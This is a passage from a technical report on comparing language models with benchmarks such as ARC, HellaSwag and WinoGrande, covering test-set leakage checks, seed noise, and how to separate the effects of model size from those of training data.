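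Some of this disagreement is noise, since models of the same size often differ by less than a benchmark can detect. The table also covers all 24 benchmarks, and agreement between ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande may well be higher. Some of the disagreement could still reflect real differences in what the tests measure. The common factor is the simplest explanation when a 1-billion-parameter model trails a 13-billion-parameter one on all three. But if one 7-billion-parameter model beats another on ARC and loses to it on HellaSwag, both by more than the margin of error, the two may have different strengths that a single number would not show.

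### Potential and performance

The main objection to training before the test is that it evaluates a model nobody has released. Someone who plans to use Llama 3 8B as it is needs to know how well it performs now, and a ranking of fine-tuned versions could lead them to choose a worse model. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They say their method measures a model's potential, and recommend using it alongside ordinary testing.

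A model can learn to exploit a benchmark's flaws from its training questions, as BERT did on SWAG. Fine-tuning every model on HellaSwag's training set gives them all the same chance to do this, so the comparison may be fair but still not measure common sense. Using practice questions from other benchmarks, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning the 56 models in the earlier study took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 graphics processors, compared with about 400 for all the evaluations. The average was roughly 180 hours per model, though the largest models account for much of the total. Zhang and colleagues reply that fewer benchmarks are needed once the rankings agree. That is true when choosing between models of very different sizes, but the rankings still agree poorly among models of 7 billion parameters, where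 the choice is often hardest. Some companies don't allow customers to fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks have no training set. ARC's training set is small, since only 1,418 of its 2,590 Challenge questions are outside the test set.

The right comparison depends on the decision:

- For a model that will be used as released, test it as released, with the kind of prompt it will receive.
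- For a base model that a team will fine-tune, compare the candidates after the same fine-tuning, preferably on material from the intended task.
- To find out whose training text or design gives more knowledge for the same compute, use cloze scores, or lettered scores after equal practice. Raw scores with lettered options would credit a developer's practice questions to the rest of the training.

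Ranking base models by their bits per byte on new text takes less compute than fine-tuning them. Zhang and colleagues did this with Wikipedia text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen, and compared the ranking with those after fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.91 for HellaSwag, 0.89 for WinoGrande and 0.85 for ARC. They left out the Gemma models because the software measured their bits per byte unreliably. The models again covered a wide range of sizes, so these correlations don't justify trusting small differences in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers. The method also works poorly for models tuned to follow instructions.

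### Which questions are on the web

Leaked questions call for different checks. If the training text is public, the simplest is to search it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text, which anyone can query online. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted it as found if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in the text. They tested up to 1,000 questions per benchmark:

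| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| ARC Easy | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ARC is the most exposed to leaks, probably because quiz websites copy the school exams its questions come from. Exposure depends heavily on the training text. Pythia's training text, the Pile, contains almost none of the ARC questions, while OLMo 2's training mixture drew on DCLM, as *Gaperon* (2025) notes. Unless its developers removed the questions, OLMo 2 may have seen about a third of the test that Pythia had not.

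A match does not always include the answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the matches from all the benchmarks, and it found the exact answer in about 83% of those in DCLM. The search also misses questions with small changes in wording or even capitalization.

HellaSwag's zeros do not rule out help from training text. In DCLM, 341 of the 1,000 HellaSwag openings matched in part, with 20% to 80% of their pieces found. The right ending to a WikiHow item is the next part of the article, so a model trained on the article may recognize that ending without having seen HellaSwag. *Gaperon*, a report on a set of French and English models, addresses this by scoring the video captions and the WikiHow items separately. If a model leads only on the WikiHow items, its training text may be the reason, although those items also differ from the captions in length and quality.

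Other counts for WinoGrande are low too. *WinoWhat* cites a search that found 1.1% of the validation set online, and OpenAI reported about 0.9% for GPT-4's training text. Counts for smaller training collections vary with the method. *FLUX* (2026) reports overlaps with 82 HellaSwag items, 29 ARC items and 3 WinoGrande items in about 60 billion tokens. The developer of L20-Edu-135M removed 11 training examples that overlapped with ARC and 6 with HellaSwag, but cautions that this does not prove the rest is clean.

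A simple formula gives the most that leaked questions can add to a score. If a share *f* of the questions leaked, and the model would otherwise have got a share *p* of those right, then

largest possible gain = *f* × (1 − *p*).

On ARC, with *f* at 32.6%, a model that would otherwise score 60% could gain up to 13 points, but one that would score 95% could gain only 1.6. On WinoGrande, with *f* at 1.1% and *p* at 75%, the limit is 0.3 points, far too small to detect. Actual gains should be smaller, because models don't memorize all of their training data.

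### Getting a model to recite the test

Most companies do not publish their training text, so evidence of leaked questions has to come from the model. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four recent base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A base model usually continues with more questions in the same style. The researchers checked whether any of these were other questions from the same test. They counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, all its options and the right answer, none of which had been in the prompt.

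Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, another science test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of it. The models reproduced much less of the three benchmarks in this report. No model reproduced a complete HellaSwag question. On ARC, ERNIE reproduced 2.7% of the questions and the other three models reproduced none.

All four models appeared to reproduce 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but this is not evidence that the questions leaked. WinoGrande's sentences come in twins, so a model that sees "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases" can write the version with "harder" without having seen it before. On WinoGrande, this check should exclude the twin of the question in the prompt.

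A negative result is only weak evidence that a question did not leak, since a model can recognize a question that it would not recite. But the test needs only the model and the benchmark, and a complete match on a long question is hard to explain unless the question was in the training data.

### What a positive result should change

Qin and colleagues count every leaked question as wrong. This lowers ERNIE's ARC score from 98.0% to 95.3% and moves it from first to last of the four models. The penalty is too harsh for estimating a gap, because a strong model would have got most of those questions right without having seen them.

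The drop in ERNIE's score corresponds to 32 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. If those questions are instead removed for every model, ERNIE gets 1,117 of the remaining 1,140 right, or 98.0%, the same as before. The runner-up, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base, scored 96.5% on the full test. If the 32 questions were no harder or easier for it than the rest, it would score about the same without them, and ERNIE would stay in first place. ERNIE's OpenBookQA result is still a reason to distrust its ARC score, since it may remember questions that it did not recite.

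When many questions match, it helps to compare the gap on the matched questions with the gap on the rest. Suppose model A leads model B by 12 points on ARC, and a third of the questions appear in A's training text only. If the lead is 20 points on those questions and 8 on the others, leakage probably explains part of it, and 8 points is the better estimate. If the lead is about 12 on both, the matches made little difference. The matched questions may also be easier or more familiar, so a third model trained on text without them is a useful control.

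*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applies this kind of check to a comparison of training data. It found 80 HellaSwag items and 10 items from the two halves of ARC in its DCLM training text, along with items from other tests, and re-scored its models with those items excluded from the tests. Models trained on selected text led those trained on randomly chosen text by 3.11 points before the exclusion and 3.16 points after it, so leaked test questions could not explain the lead.

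Removing questions makes a benchmark less precise. ARC is still usable without the third of its questions that appear in DCLM, since about 790 remain and the paired margin of error grows from 2.8 points to about 3.4. Removing 85% of OpenBookQA would leave only 73 of its 500 questions, so a comparison involving ERNIE would need a different benchmark.

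## Separating the effect of parameter count from that of training data

A lead that survives the earlier checks can still have several causes. The better model may have more parameters, it may have trained on more text, or its developers may have chosen better text. Each cause needs its own comparison, in which the two models differ in only one respect:

| What differs | What stays the same | What the gap measures |
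|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Number of tokens, data recipe | Effect of size |
| Number of training tokens | Parameter count, data recipe | Effect of longer training |
| Data recipe | Parameter count, number of tokens | Effect of the choice of text |

The models should also have the same design, tokenizer and training settings, except for settings such as the learning rate that have to suit the model's size.

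Published models rarely allow any of these comparisons, because developers want the best model at each size and change whatever improves it. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, differ in how they were trained as well as in size. Meta made the 1B model by cutting down an 8B model and then training it to imitate other models' predictions, as Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues note in *SmolLM2* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are the same size, but they differ in both the amount of training text (7 trillion and 18 trillion tokens) and its content.

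Comparing checkpoints from a single training run holds parameter count fixed, but usually does not isolate the effect of the amount of training data. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from halfway through tends to score worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. Many also change the mixture of text during the run. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2, a model of 1.7 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens in four stages, and adjusted the mixture at each stage according to benchmark scores. Repeating such a run with a single change is expensive, since SmolLM2 took about $250,000 worth of computing.

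### An approximate split for Pythia and OLMo

Some older models come close enough for a rough estimate. These are cloze scores from Gu and colleagues:

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31.4 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 44.6 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| OLMo-1B | 38.6 | 65.2 | 59.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 46.4 | 78.1 | 68.5 |

The two Pythia models were trained on the same text, the Pile, for about 300 billion tokens each, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of size. The larger model, Pythia-6.9B, has about seven times as many parameters as the smaller and scores 13.2 points higher on ARC, 18.1 higher on HellaSwag and 9.6 higher on WinoGrande.

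OLMo-1B scores 7.2, 17.2 and 6.6 points higher than Pythia-1B on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, respectively, although the two models are nearly the same size. OLMo-1B trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as Pythia-1B, and its tokens came from a different collection, Dolma. The models also differ in design and tokenizer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of any one factor.

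Training compute is about six times parameters times tokens, so both steps multiply it by about seven, or by more for OLMo-1B if its token count was higher. The table therefore roughly compares the gains from using the same extra compute for more parameters or for more tokens. Pythia-6.7B beats OLMo-1B by 6.0 points on ARC, 0.9 on HellaSwag and 3.0 on WinoGrande. The 95% margins for independent models are about 4 points on all three tests, including HellaSwag, where Gu and colleagues used only 1,000 questions. Only the ARC difference is clearly larger than chance in the choice of questions would produce. The extra parameters therefore raised the ARC score more than the extra tokens and the newer text combined, while the gains on HellaSwag were about equal.

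With OLMo-7B, the table also allows a split of the whole gap between Pythia-1B and OLMo-7B. One can change the size first, going through Pythia-6.7B, or change the family first, going through OLMo-1B. The two routes give different answers, and averaging them treats size and family alike:

| Benchmark | Whole gap | Size effect within Pythia | Size effect within OLMo | Average share due to size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
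| ARC | 15.0 | 13.2 | 7.8 | 70% |
| HellaSwag | 30.1 | 18.1 | 12.9 | 51% |
| WinoGrande | 15.8 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 59% |

The remaining share is due to the combined differences between the families in training tokens, text and design. Correcting for guessing would not change these percentages, because it rescales every gap on a benchmark by the same factor.

The ARC figure is the least certain, since size accounts for 88% of the gap (13.2 points) by one route and 52% (7.8 points) by the other. These size effects differ by 5.4 points, which is within the 5.6-point margin of error for a difference between two gaps, so they may be equal. Reporting the range is safer than reporting the average.

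Comparing TinyLlama-1.1B with OLMo-1B helps separate the effect of the number of training tokens from that of the choice of text. The two models are about the same size and were both trained on trillions of tokens, but from different collections. Gu and colleagues report that TinyLlama-1.1B scores 38.1% on ARC, 60.8% on HellaSwag and 60.1% on WinoGrande. It is within a point of OLMo-1B on ARC and WinoGrande, which suggests that most of OLMo-1B's advantage over Pythia-1B on those tests came from the number of tokens. It trails OLMo-1B by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, just outside the margin, so the choice of text probably matters more there. Both newer collections may also be better than the Pile in ways that these scores cannot show.

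### Twenty-five recipes under the same conditions

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of data recipes. The team trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 runs. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. Heineman and colleagues used the same 25 recipes in their study of signal and noise.

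The recipes include well-known collections such as C4, Dolma, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, along with modified versions of them. The five versions of Dolma 1.7 are the original and four copies that leave out code, both code and mathematics, Reddit posts, or a set of instruction tasks. Several other recipes filter the same web text by different quality standards, and three mix Dolma with DCLM in different proportions.

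Magnusson and colleagues ranked the recipes by their average accuracy over three complete 1-billion-parameter runs, in the cloze format. They treated this ranking as the true one and checked how well smaller models predicted it. Averaged over ten benchmarks, results from 150-million-parameter models gave the correct order for about 80% of recipe pairs. Training one of these models takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model.

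The benchmarks differed greatly in how much compute a good prediction required. ARC Easy gave reliable rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models used, while HellaSwag needed far more than ARC Easy. On both HellaSwag and WinoGrande, small models were of little use for prediction below a certain amount of compute, above which predictions improved steadily. This is probably because models on the flat start of the S-shaped curve score close to chance whatever the recipe.

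A small team that tests its training-data recipes only on WinoGrande may see no difference between them and wrongly conclude that the choice of training text doesn't affect WinoGrande scores.

### Spread and seed noise

Magnusson and colleagues explain much of the difference between benchmarks with two quantities. The spread is the standard deviation of the recipes' average scores. The seed noise is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe with different seeds. These quantities are similar to the signal and noise in the signal-to-noise ratio described earlier, except that the noise is measured across repeated runs instead of across the last checkpoints of one run.

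A simple model shows how the two interact. Suppose recipe A is truly better than recipe B by *d* points, and the seed noise of a single run is *σ* points. If a team trains each recipe once, the chance that A comes out ahead is

Φ( *d* ÷ (√2 × *σ*) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 appears because both runs contribute noise. With a true difference of 1 point and noise of 1 point, A wins 76% of the time. Halving the noise raises this to 92%, and a true difference of 3 points raises it to 98%. Averaging three runs per recipe divides the noise by √3, which raises the original 76% to 89%.

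A benchmark can therefore rank recipes well either because their scores are widely spread, as on ARC Easy, or because the noise is low, as on MMLU. Even in the larger models, at 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points for some recipes on most tests. At a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of equally good recipes would differ by more than 5.5 points one time in twenty.

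Replacing accuracy with the probability of the right answer often widens the spread of scores or reduces their noise. Magnusson and colleagues used the probability only for the small models and kept accuracy as the target for the large ones. This avoids the problem in Heineman and colleagues' results for bits per byte, where the target appeared to change with the predictor. With the target fixed, small models still ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly on ARC and HellaSwag using 0.01% of the large models' compute, roughly what it takes to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens.

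The probability of the right answer loses its advantage over accuracy as the small models approach the target size, and accuracy tends to be the better predictor within a factor of ten of the target's compute. In the smallest models, the summed probability of all the answers, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the right one. This suggests that the right answer's probability partly measures a model's familiarity with a test's subject and vocabulary, as well as its ability to pick out the correct answer.

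### What DataDecide cannot separate

All the models in DataDecide were trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter model was trained on 15 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion. The collection isolates the effect of the data recipe very well, but comparing two model sizes in it measures the combined effect of more parameters and more tokens.

The standard scaling law fitted by Magnusson and colleagues predicts loss from total compute and then accuracy from loss. Its accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 3.1 points, while those of a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens were off by 65.4 points. This is probably because parameters and tokens always rose together, so the fit could not separate their effects on loss.

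None of the eight scaling laws tested was a more efficient way to choose between recipes than ranking small models of a single size. An error of 3 points is small for a forecast, but it can be larger than the difference between two recipes. In principle, a scaling law can predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, whereas ranking at a single size assumes that the order will stay the same.

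### Educational and conversational text

Ben Allal and colleagues compared two well-known web datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, under matched conditions. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of each dataset and of two mixtures of them. FineWeb-Edu contains pages that a classifier rated as educational. DCLM contains pages that another classifier scored as similar to instruction-following data and to popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

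| Training text | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| DCLM | 53.5 | 62.3 |

The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scores 4.0 points higher on ARC, and the one trained on DCLM scores 2.2 points higher on HellaSwag. Both models are the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, so neither parameter count nor training length can explain these differences. The pattern fits the content of the two datasets, since educational pages cover more of ARC's school science and conversational pages are closer to HellaSwag's everyday scenes. The results table has no row for WinoGrande, although the team lists it among its tests. The ARC scores probably combine the Challenge and Easy Sets, because they are too high for models of this size on the Challenge Set alone in the cloze format.

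The mixtures give some idea of the noise. If the scores depended smoothly on the proportions, the mixture with 40% FineWeb-Edu should fall between its neighbors in the table. Instead it has the lowest ARC score and a lower HellaSwag score than either neighbor. Noise of about a point would account for this. The 4-point gap on ARC is therefore more convincing than the 2.2-point gap on HellaSwag, although HellaSwag scores usually vary less between seeds.

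A gain on one test does not have to lower the score on the other. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) filtered a version of FineWeb-Edu for pages that teach well. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of pages, then trained a smaller model to reproduce its judgments and scored 322 million pages with that model. The main filter kept the roughly 16% of pages that were above the median on each of factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure.

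They then trained four 1-billion-parameter models on about 45 billion tokens each. Mathematics and code made up the same 30% of each model's training text, and only the web text differed. Compared with plain FineWeb-Edu, the filtered mixtures gained roughly three to five points on both ARC and HellaSwag, and less on WinoGrande. Their ARC score also combines the Easy and Challenge Sets.

Each mixture had only one training run. The published error margins account for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training seed, and seed noise as large as the highest in DataDecide could produce a difference of this size. Three filtered mixtures showed similar gains, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all three were compared with the same baseline run, which may have scored low by chance. The best filter was accidentally stricter about teaching structure, and more lenient about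 the other two qualities, than the researchers had planned. It raised the average over nine tests by 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the planned filter.

### Word frequencies

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* offers a simple explanation for why particular text helps on particular tests. It measures how closely the word frequencies in a training collection match those in a benchmark:

mismatch = −Σ *Q*(*w*) × log₂ *P*(*w*).

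*Q*(*w*) is the fraction of the benchmark's words that are *w*, *P*(*w*) is the same fraction for the training text, and the sum runs over all the words in the benchmark. The result, called unigram cross-entropy, is in bits, and a lower value means a closer match.

In an invented test with only three words, "then" makes up half the text and "water" and "energy" a quarter each. A collection with the same proportions has a mismatch of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A more scientific collection, in which "energy" makes up half and the other two words a quarter each, has a mismatch of 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. The calculation uses no language model and ignores word order and meaning.

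The researchers trained models of 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks in their main comparison, the lower a collection's mismatch with the benchmark, the more accurate the models trained on it. FineWeb-Edu had the closest match and the highest scores on both ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. C4 had the closest match and the highest score on HellaSwag, even though it is the oldest of the three collections and is generally considered lower in quality. The study did not include WinoGrande.

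C4's result suggests that HellaSwag is not a good general measure of data quality. But the three collections differ in much more than word frequencies, so this comparison does not show that the frequencies caused the scores.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it varies the match within one collection. The researchers ranked DCLM's documents by how much each improved the match to seven tests, including HellaSwag and both halves of ARC. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents, or from the whole collection. The average score on the seven tests rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 points for each bit of mismatch removed. The average on four other tests showed no such trend.

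Choosing documents by their words also changes their subjects and style, so word frequencies may partly be a proxy for subject and style. The selection used the words of the tests themselves, so the gains are an upper limit on what a developer could expect without targeting particular benchmarks.

### A cleaner split between size and text

The same study provides what the Pythia and OLMo models could not, a controlled comparison of size and text together. The researchers trained models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using either random documents or the best-matching 20%. All four combinations trained on 70 billion tokens, with three seeds each:

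| Average score | 1.34B, random | 1.34B, selected | 3.33B, random | 3.33B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tests used for the selection | 59.12 | 61.85 | 62.80 | 64.64 |
| Four other tests | 42.60 | 43.40 | 44.85 | 45.61 |

On the seven tests, multiplying the parameters by 2.5 adds 3.7 points when the models are trained on random text and 2.8 when they are trained on selected text. Training on selected instead of random text adds 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger. The total gap between the small model trained on random text and the large model trained on selected text is 5.5 points. Averaging the two effects of each factor attributes 3.2 of those points to size and 2.3 to the text. All four effects are several times larger than the variation between seeds.

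On the four other tests, the larger model scores 2.2 points higher than the smaller one when both are trained on random text. Selecting the training text adds only 0.8 points at either size, which is within the noise for the smaller model. In this experiment, extra parameters helped fairly generally, while selection helped mainly on the tests it targeted.

When the training text of two published models is unknown, a lead on one benchmark that is missing from others of similar difficulty is more likely to come from the choice of text than from size. This check is only suggestive, because a longer training run or a generally better recipe could raise every score, just as extra parameters do. The published averages also don't report ARC and HellaSwag separately.

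### Does knowledge need parameters and reasoning need data?

A common idea is that parameters store facts, while reasoning improves with more training text. If so, ARC scores should depend more on parameter count, and scores on commonsense tests should depend more on the number of training tokens.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested a version of this idea by fixing the compute and varying how they divided it between parameters and training tokens. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, a team can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million parameters on 5 billion. The best division for a given skill lies somewhere between too few parameters and too few tokens. The researchers found that division at nine levels of compute, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters.

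Roberts and colleagues found that the best division of compute between parameters and training tokens depended on the task. The best division had more parameters and fewer tokens for questions about facts than for general text, and fewer parameters and more tokens for code. They confirmed this on a second group of datasets.

The difference might have arisen because their training text contained about three times as much factual material as code, so they repeated the experiment at the lowest compute level with other proportions. For both facts and code, adding more relevant text shifted the best split between parameters and training data towards more parameters. But when the proportions were equal, facts still needed more parameters than code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress because a model has to store each one separately, whereas code follows rules that the model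 can reuse.

This suggests that ARC scores may also benefit more from extra parameters than from extra tokens. The factual datasets included the subjects in MMLU that depend on knowledge, and many ARC questions are similar. The Pythia and OLMo scores on ARC also followed this pattern. Roberts and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, but this matters little here because Bhagia and colleagues found that models of different sizes share roughly one curve from loss to accuracy on each benchmark. The division between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss should therefore also give the highest accuracy.

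The study is much less informative about HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It used code to represent reasoning, and writing a program has little in common with choosing the end of a caption or working out which of two people had less time to get ready. It also concerns how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training data. A test can favor putting more of that compute into parameters and still show a smaller gap between two model sizes than another test.

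For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. Developers can add parameters to such models without adding compute, and these had 8 to 256 experts per layer. HellaSwag scores rose steadily with the total number of parameters, as did scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose and then fell, peaking at about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters in total.

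Nakamura and colleagues conclude that memorization benefits from more parameters, and they count HellaSwag as a test of memorization. That label is doubtful, and their own description of the tests lists HellaSwag under commonsense reasoning. A simpler explanation for the steady rise in HellaSwag scores is that the models with more parameters predicted text better, and HellaSwag in the cloze format is largely a test of text prediction. HellaSwag's error rate did follow the training loss closely, whatever share of the experts was active.

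The experiment also can't show whether HellaSwag scores depend more on parameter count than on the number of training tokens, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore changed only with parameter count. The experiment did not include ARC or WinoGrande.

The result is still useful for comparing mixture-of-experts models. If two such models have the same number of active parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens, the one with more total parameters will probably score higher on HellaSwag. A comparison at "equal compute" should therefore list both active and total parameter counts.

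### The best mixture changes with size

Size and text also interact, so a recipe that wins in a small model may not be the best choice for a large one. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, studied this with mixtures of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and what they call knowledge text. They proposed that the loss of a model with *M* parameters is

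loss = *C* + Σ *K*ᵢ ÷ (*s*ᵢ^αᵢ × *M*^βᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the share of the training text that exercises skill *i*, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The share and the size are in the same fraction, so the benefit of adding more of one kind of text depends on how large the model is.

They fitted the formula to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active. According to the fit, as models grow, the best training data mixture for a balanced set of tests contains more knowledge text and less mathematics and code. This agrees with Roberts and colleagues' finding that learning facts takes more parameters, but the formula predicts this shift, which was not measured separately at every size.

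The prediction was tested on a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The mixture from the formula gave a weighted average of 53.2% over seven tests, compared with 51.4% for a mixture chosen on small models without regard to size. On ARC, the scores were 55.3% and 52.9%. That 2.4-point gap is within the paired margin of 2.8 points, and an older formula that handles size separately reached 55.2%. The overall advantage is better supported than an advantage on ARC. HellaSwag was one of the tests held back to check whether the mixture generalized, and WinoGrande was not included.

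DataDecide is compatible with this. Its rankings from models of 150 million parameters were correct for 80% of recipe pairs, but the other 20% could reflect real changes of order as well as noise, and its largest models have only 1 billion parameters. Choosing the exact proportions of a mixture is also a finer decision than ranking 25 recipes, some of which are very different from one another.

In the FineWeb-Edu experiment, the benefit of data selection fell by about a third when the parameter count increased 2.5 times, so the effect of training data measured at one model size is an unreliable correction at another. To estimate how much of the gap between two large models comes from their data, a team should compare the data recipes at two or more smaller sizes and check whether the difference grows or shrinks as size increases.
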